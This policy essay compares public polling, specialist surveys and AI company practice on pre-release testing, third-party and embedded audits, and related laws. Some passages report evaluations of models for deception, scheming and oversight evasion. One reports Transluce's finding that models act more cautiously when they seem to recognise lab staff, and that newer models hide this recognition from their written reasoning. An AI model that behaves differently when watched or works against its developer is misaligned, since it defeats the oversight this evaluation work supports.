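The order may reverse when the question is about government power. Verasight found that 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk (81% in its full results), which is about 1.0 on the same scale as before. In 2023 the specialists gave a mean score of 0.9 to notifying a state actor before deployment, and company respondents gave it 0.5. The public thus seems at least as willing to let the government block a release as the specialists were to support notifying it beforehand, which is a weaker measure.

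The contrast is mostly with company respondents, as academics rated notification 1.5. It also rests on 25 people and a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The specialists did favour pausing the development of dangerous models, but the statement they endorsed left that decision to the lab. The public is more willing to let somebody outside the company make it.

The wording of Verasight's question makes this power easy to support, because it assumes that someone has already found a risk. In practice, the company and the government may disagree about whether there is one. When Verasight asked the same people who should generally have the final say in disputes about safety, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure. So at least three in ten adults would let the government block a risky release but didn't say that it should generally have the final say.

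These answers can be consistent, since a person could trust the government to act on a clear finding but not to judge a difficult technical question. Others may have supported the blocking power without much thought, especially as that question had no "not sure" option.

Democrats and Republicans supported a federal power to block releases at similar rates, 83% and 80%, even though the poll took place during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over the safety of a new model. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported having government experts do the testing. Overall, 59% of likely voters supported government testing and 23% opposed it, the lowest support for any of the institute's oversight questions. The bill on company-run tests had 71% support, even though it would make the tests compulsory and the question included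 a warning about government control.

People's choice of overseer also depends on the options a poll offers. When the only options are the government and the companies, far more people choose the government, as they did in Georgia. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most trusted regulators were independent experts outside both government and the industry. Some of the support for government in the other polls probably reflects opposition to companies regulating themselves. Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse from South Fulton who took part in the Georgia poll, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies largely regulate themselves in their own interest, and that she would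 accept either government or third-party regulation.

### Distrust of the companies' own proposals

Verasight told respondents that AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry, and asked what the proposals were for. Forty-three per cent thought they were primarily designed to benefit the companies, by favouring established players and blocking competition. Nine per cent thought they were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% thought they were designed equally for both, and 33% didn't feel able to say. Among those who gave an opinion, almost two thirds thought the proposals were primarily for the companies' benefit.

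The question didn't describe any of the proposals, so the answers show general suspicion of the industry rather than a judgement on a particular bill. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

This suspicion could affect how people understand outside review. The specialists endorsed audits that labs commission, while Verasight's question mentions "independent, third-party evaluators" but not who hires them. Someone who thinks even the companies' policy proposals are self-serving may not see an auditor as independent if the company picked it from a list and agreed the terms. None of the three polls in the table asked about this. I expect support would have been lower if they had, although most people would presumably still prefer a company-paid audit to none.

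People can distrust AI companies and still hold them responsible for safety. In another poll, by Verasight, 43% said the companies that develop AI should be primarily responsible for its safety, while 28% said the government and 26% said an independent third-party body. This fits quite well with support for audits, because under an audit the company remains responsible for building a safe model and someone else checks the result.

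### Seven countries

All the polls cited so far are American. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They didn't ask about testing or audits, but measured how much people care about safety and about who is in charge.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features instead of judging each feature separately. Respondents chose between two invented proposals for regulating AI at a time. Each proposal prioritised either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, and the researchers compared how often people chose proposals with and without each feature. Because the other features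 balance out on average, the difference shows how much that feature affected the choice.

Putting safety first instead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Since every pair has one winner, safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. Putting governments in charge instead of firms made only about a quarter as much difference, or roughly three points. These figures aren't comparable with an 89% in an ordinary poll, because respondents were choosing between whole proposals. Someone who prefers government control may still pick the firm-led proposal because it puts safety first.

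The safety preference appeared in every country, although in China it wasn't statistically significant. Views on who should be in charge varied more. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. People in some other countries may therefore be less willing than Americans to give the government power over releases.

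The proposals in this experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the release of frontier models, and an independent auditor wasn't an option. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) comes a little closer to outside oversight. It reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK.

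Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but favoured government over company control more strongly. If company respondents in the 2023 survey really were less favourable towards the state, their education and status probably don't explain it. Working for a company that the state would supervise is a more likely reason.

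### Do the two groups agree?

These results may mean that specialists and the public both want these measures, and specialists want them more strongly. Under every wording in the table, majorities support the measures and at most 30% reject them. If the public were only reacting to pleasant words, we would expect support to fall sharply once people heard the arguments against the measures.

In the summer of 2025, a University of Maryland survey asked 1,202 adults about proposals to regulate AI. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, for example that too much caution would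 hurt innovation. Still, 79% then supported a compulsory government test before companies put AI programs into use, and 78% supported government audits of programs already in use.

Those programs make decisions about people in areas such as hiring and healthcare, and the tests would look for bias, illegality and security flaws, which is quite different from testing whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon. But the result suggests that people can take the objections seriously and still want the tests. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that public support depends on ignorance.

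Alternatively, the two groups may be answering different questions with very different levels of knowledge. In the summer of 2026, 24% of US adults had heard little or nothing about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of the disputed model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Probably few of them had a clear idea of what a third-party evaluator does.

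Some of the support may also reflect a general wish to rein in AI companies. Verasight told half of its sample that an unnamed senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% were in favour. Independent review had 89% support, 20 points more, so people do distinguish between proposals. But that 89% is less remarkable given how many people supported the stock transfer, since independent review sounds far more moderate.

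The public may also want different tests than specialists do. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, 88% of voters wanted evaluations to cover national security, and 87% wanted them to cover effects on children and families. The specialists' statement on dangerous capabilities gave misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples. An audit of those capabilities could satisfy specialists and still leave out effects on children and families.

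The first reading seems right about the basic demand that someone outside the company should check a powerful model before release. Specialists know far more about testing than the public and also support such checks, and the Maryland survey gives some reason to think the public would still support them if it learned more. The second reading better explains the differences over government power, because what people want a government to do with a test result depends on how much they think the test can show.

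Half of the Republican voters polled by Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. Drug regulators have long experience deciding what counts as adequate evidence, but specialists pointed out in both 2023 and 2024 that AI testing had no comparable standards. The two groups would probably disagree most about a model with unclear test results. A voter who has drug approval in mind would expect the government to keep the model off the market until the company proved it safe, while a specialist might doubt that any existing test could prove that.

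## What AI companies do: testing before release and access for outside auditors

The leading AI developers test their main models for dangerous capabilities, and some also let outsiders test them before release. But outside testers often get only a few days, and the company largely decides what they may see. Outside reviews of a company's safety decisions are newer and rarer.

| Measure | Specialists in favour, 2023 | Practice in 2026 | Main evidence |
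|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98% | Five large developers have published safety frameworks, some with vague thresholds or unclear authority to stop a release | Company documents, graded by the Future of Life Institute's panel |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 98% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do best; xAI's tests have large gaps | The same |
| Third-party model audit | 98% | OpenAI has admitted outside testers since GPT-4, in one recent case for four working days | OpenAI's own account and a tester's disclosure |
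| Governance audit | 86% | METR has started work at Anthropic that covers company practices; OpenAI's pilot concentrates on models and tests | Company announcements and press reports |

### The AI Safety Index

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mainly from public material such as model cards, research papers and benchmark results. It also sent out a questionnaire, with six questions on external testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

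Seven reviewers then graded the companies in six domains. They applied absolute standards, so every company could have done well. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute published the average grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall result and the three domains most relevant to testing and audits.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
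|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade covers what companies have done, not what they have promised. Three of its six indicators concern internal testing: dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability, and human uplift trials. The other three concern outside scrutiny: independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). A C+ could come from good internal tests and mediocre external ones, or the reverse. The institute puts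 OpenAI ahead in this domain for its broader set of evaluations and its varied external testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade.

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more reliable than small differences within it. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, so one reviewer out of seven can move a company's average by at most about 0.6 points. Anthropic is two points ahead of xAI. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

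Disclosure also affects the ranking. The five companies that answered the questionnaire have the five highest scores. Answering it is an indicator in another domain, and reviewers have less to reward when a company says little. So an F for risk assessment means that reviewers found little evidence of good testing, but the company may still do some. The low grade may be fair anyway, since the public can't rely on tests it never hears about.

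The panel probably grades strictly, since it includes Sneha Revanur, who runs a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation, and several academics who work on large-scale AI risks. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B, but would have been very unlikely to rank Mistral above it.

### Testing inside the company

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. Without a threshold, a company can run a test properly and then decide that almost any result is acceptable.

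xAI shows the problem most clearly. According to the institute, nothing in its procedures connects a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Its published evaluations also contain no data on whether its models can carry out AI research themselves. Anthropic's evaluations of that ability are solid, as are its tests for scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share), and the institute credits its testers with working hard to bring out what the models can do.

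OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove that power and assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards. Practice seems to be weaker on assessment before internal use, which the 2023 specialists were also less enthusiastic about.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies. NPR reports that system cards usually include test results but can give little detail about how the company obtained them. Readers can often learn that a model passed a test, but not how hard anyone tried to make it fail. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

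### Outside testing before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models before deployment, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, external teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which contains an answer to an earlier questionnaire, gives more detail on OpenAI's model o3. The American and British government AI safety institutes tested it, as did three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions as well as the candidates for launch. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI had only announced a plan to commission audits, so it has since adopted part of what the specialists endorsed.

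But the time available is often very short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed its terms for testing OpenAI's Astra before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four, NPR reports. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

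Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Companies have a much stronger interest in giving evaluators less time than evaluators have in asking for more. If a developer waits twenty business days, or four weeks, a rival may release first. The developer could avoid the delay by handing over an earlier version of the model, but then the evaluators would test something different from what the public gets.

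### Looking at the company as a whole

METR made an early attempt to examine whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The developers also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public report after the developers approved what it could disclose.

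This exercise covers models that a company uses but hasn't released, which a test tied to a public launch would miss. METR plans to repeat it periodically. It comes closer to a governance audit than a test of a single model does, but the participants control what is disclosed, which limits how much an outsider can check.

Governance audits seem largely absent elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, but recommends that Google DeepMind introduce an independent audit and an executive risk officer, and that Meta establish a way to audit its framework. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign of a chief risk officer at the labs. Three years later, Google DeepMind still has no chief risk officer, or none that outsiders can identify.

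### How earlier promises fared

In 2023, 15 companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that included testing, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a study that scored all 16 found average compliance of 53%. The seven that signed first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

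These figures are second-hand and not fully consistent. The two group averages imply 56% for the first 15 companies, so the overall figure can be 53% only if Apple is included with a very low score, but the summary describes Apple as not fully assessed. Either figure indicates partial compliance overall.

Red teaming, the commitment closest to pre-deployment testing, had average compliance of 62%. OpenAI scored 100% and three companies scored zero. Average compliance with "third-party reporting" was only 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero. But under that commitment, companies had to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, which they could do with a bug bounty, so the low figure is weak evidence about audits.

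At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed, and five of those seven now have a framework. The exceptions are Z.ai, which has published none, and Mistral, which the institute urges to publish a full one. Publishing a framework is relatively easy, since each company writes its own and can change it later.

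The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a dangerous threshold. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

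The argument for this change has some merit, because if one careful company stops and the others continue, the pause may mostly help the less careful ones. Participants in the 2023 workshop had already doubted that a lab would give up profit for safety on its own. But the specialists' statement on pausing, which 92% supported, contained no exception for competition, and a promise that lapses when a rival is close will rarely apply when companies are competing closely.

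Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause if companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. Someone would have to verify such a pause, which is one reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

### Four levels of assurance

Whether that arrangement improves on existing practice depends on how much an auditor can conclude from it. Brundage and colleagues developed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. A company can therefore raise its level only by letting auditors check more, not by improving the model.

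| Level | How far auditors can go | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
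| AAL-3 | They take still fewer of the company's claims for granted and cover its systems, procedures and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. This can include access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, an auditor might let only some of its team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

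Even after a long on-site audit, a finding can become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Their rules on auditors' independence apply at every level.

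An evaluator with four days and a reduced scope would struggle to do even what AAL-1 describes. METR's company-wide review in early 2026 went further than most because it included internal models and private information on their use, but it still relied partly on information the companies supplied.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write this scheme, and those organisations now do some of the auditing. They have an interest in deeper access, but they also know from experience what they can't check without it.

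### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the evaluators would be free to publish their main findings about risks, incidents and practices, and about any access they had been refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Ough notes that safety initiatives in this industry don't always last. OpenAI, for example, created a "superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

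Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, test safeguards and work as an attacker would. Anthropic also admits that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more concrete. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share details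 of architecture after an internal review if they are important enough to a question about risk.

The table sets Anthropic's main arrangements beside those of OpenAI's November pilot.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
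| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Limited to a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
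| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers; six weeks | Nothing public about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
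| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

By the end of November, Anthropic had given one evaluator most of what it had promised. OpenAI had opened parts of its work to four evaluators, but not on the terms Altman described. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. However, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

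The gap is largest for governance. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce may come closer to this in early 2027, when it plans a second assessment of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

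The assessors also can't read the messages OpenAI's staff send one another on Slack, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. Those messages may show who objected to a decision, which formal documents tend to leave out.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, noting that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the assessment teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so readers may want to discount the article's tone, but the restrictions themselves appear in the announcements.

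In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI does promise some safeguards: procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest, and waiting periods, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. This kind of company access barely existed a year earlier, and a team of six with four months can find out far more than a team with four days.

METR's work at Anthropic looks like a serious attempt at AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it covers the company's practices and makes the evaluators less dependent on what managers choose to tell them. OpenAI's four assignments go deeper than earlier outside tests, but each covers only part of what happens at the company. Together they wouldn't amount to an audit of the whole company, particularly as each assessor works on different terms. Both judgements are provisional. If Apollo started when OpenAI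 announced the pilot, its four months will end around mid-March 2027.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It took no payment for its August review of OpenAI. METR does admit to a softer conflict of interest, NPR reports. It needs access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

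Refusing payment protects METR's independence but limits how far others can copy its approach. Donors might support a few evaluators, but perhaps not a system that continuously examines every frontier developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that somebody has to pay for the work and that evaluators need a viable business model.

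Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest much more in building up this kind of evaluation, at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. But Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's own sales. When NPR asked both companies about this, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't mention the problem.

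The partnership looks awkward under Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic in that sense, but a firm can have a strong reason to please a business partner even if it could survive without that partner.

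Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That work may be useful for safety without being an audit. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, which could be a sign of independence.

### Who decides what the public reads

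The sharpest dispute was over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised them the right to publish without editorial control, and OpenAI said they should have editorial independence. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. One of them said Anthropic's position in some talks had changed by 8 October.

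Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said it had made clear to familiar evaluators that they control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

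The terms Anthropic later announced are consistent with its reply. NDTV reports that the company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. This lets Anthropic build trust gradually, but a new evaluator needs the company's approval to publish criticism until Anthropic moves it to a higher tier.

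Companies have reason to be cautious because the same evaluators may work with their competitors, and what they learn about a model's design could be very valuable. Companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe embedded teams, or barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic's arrangement with METR instead keeps the six people separate. According to Clubic, even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six people's work.

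A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, a training method might make a model both more powerful and harder to monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI say they won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but readers can't see what was redacted. Allowing evaluators to say that a redaction matters, as both METR and Apollo can, is a sensible compromise because it at least stops a company from making an incomplete report look complete.

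The report on OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face shows that a company can influence a report without having a veto over it. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, which is reassuring, but tone and emphasis also shape what most readers remember. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, broad access and protection for auditors from retaliation.

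OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time for the company to fix problems before a report appears, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense if the public needs the report to judge a model that the company is about to release.

### Too few people and unreliable tests

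Even with unrestricted access, evaluators would have more material than they could read. For the Hugging Face review, OpenAI first allowed the researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, team member Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

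The embedded teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still prefers six people to none, and wants Anthropic to add more as its models become more capable.

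Rotation matters because evaluators who share an office with the people they examine may come to like them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls embedding a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares this worry, but he also insists that auditors need people more than documents, since nobody can make sense of a million files without help. Auditors can't get that help while keeping their distance from staff, so the practical answer is probably to limit how long each auditor stays.

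Better access also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result means much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the tests are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

Models can also behave differently when they seem to recognise the user. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they appeared to be dealing with AI lab employees. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

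Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling won't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators embedded in a company can combine such sampling with tests. Apollo will run its own tests at OpenAI and examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during real internal use, which an outsider who only sends questions to a model cannot check.

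Testing is still useful. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models aren't cheating on tasks to pursue a long-term goal, which he considers very good news. Stosz thinks evaluation results remain among the best evidence the industry has.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wants companies to test one another's models, including those of several Chinese developers. These testers would have the right skills, but the 2023 specialists were much less keen on scrutiny by other labs than on third-party audits. An industry body could set common minimum times and standards of evidence, though the companies would still be supervising themselves.

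Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. She wants common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement that companies fix what evaluators find. At present, a company that invites auditors in can read their report and release the model anyway.

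## What AI companies ask of lawmakers when testing or audits would be compulsory

For now, companies mostly decide whether to admit auditors and whether to act on the auditors' findings. A law could require them to do both, and companies' positions on such laws have varied from bill to bill. OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory audits in 2023, opposed a California bill that included them in 2024, and supported the audit provisions of a federal bill in September 2026. Anthropic gave the California bill cautious support and later drafted a bill of its own. Meta opposed the California bill and refused to sign a European code with an outside-evaluation clause, but it has joined a voluntary pledge to hire an auditor.

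| Measure | Testing and audits | Company positions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety tests before release; yearly outside audits from 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments; Elon Musk in favour | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused | In use, but signing is voluntary |
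| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety framework and risk assessments; a draft also had yearly audits from 2030 | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted federal or EU commitments to count as compliance | Became law in September 2025 without audits |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Published safety protocol; an early version also had yearly audits | An Anthropic co-founder criticised its breadth; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed law | Became law in December 2025 without audits |
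| FRONTIER Act, US House, July 2026 | Yearly audits of large developers; continuing outside assessment of the largest | OpenAI supports the outside assessment | In committee and being rewritten |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator | Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### Altman's request and SB 1047

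On 16 May 2023, eight days after the specialists' survey closed, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. He also asked for safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, and for independent experts to audit whether models met them. He was asking for more than the specialists had endorsed, since they had only judged what labs should do.

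He later changed his mind about licensing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. That view is compatible with supporting compulsory audits, because a law can require an audit without making release depend on the result.

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, gave the companies specific proposed rules to respond to. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether they complied.

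OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta was particularly worried about liability for models it gives away and others modify.

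Anthropic negotiated instead, asking legislators in July to drop a planned state agency and to limit enforcement before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted several of its proposals and publicly credited the company. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, although he wasn't certain. The amended bill still required a yearly audit, so Anthropic, a frontier developer, accepted compulsory audits in a bill close to becoming law.

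In his veto message, Newsom also focused on issues other than audits. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

### Audit clauses that disappeared

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote in September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

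The RAISE Act had a similar history. An early version required yearly third-party audits, but the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 didn't. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, then signed it that December.

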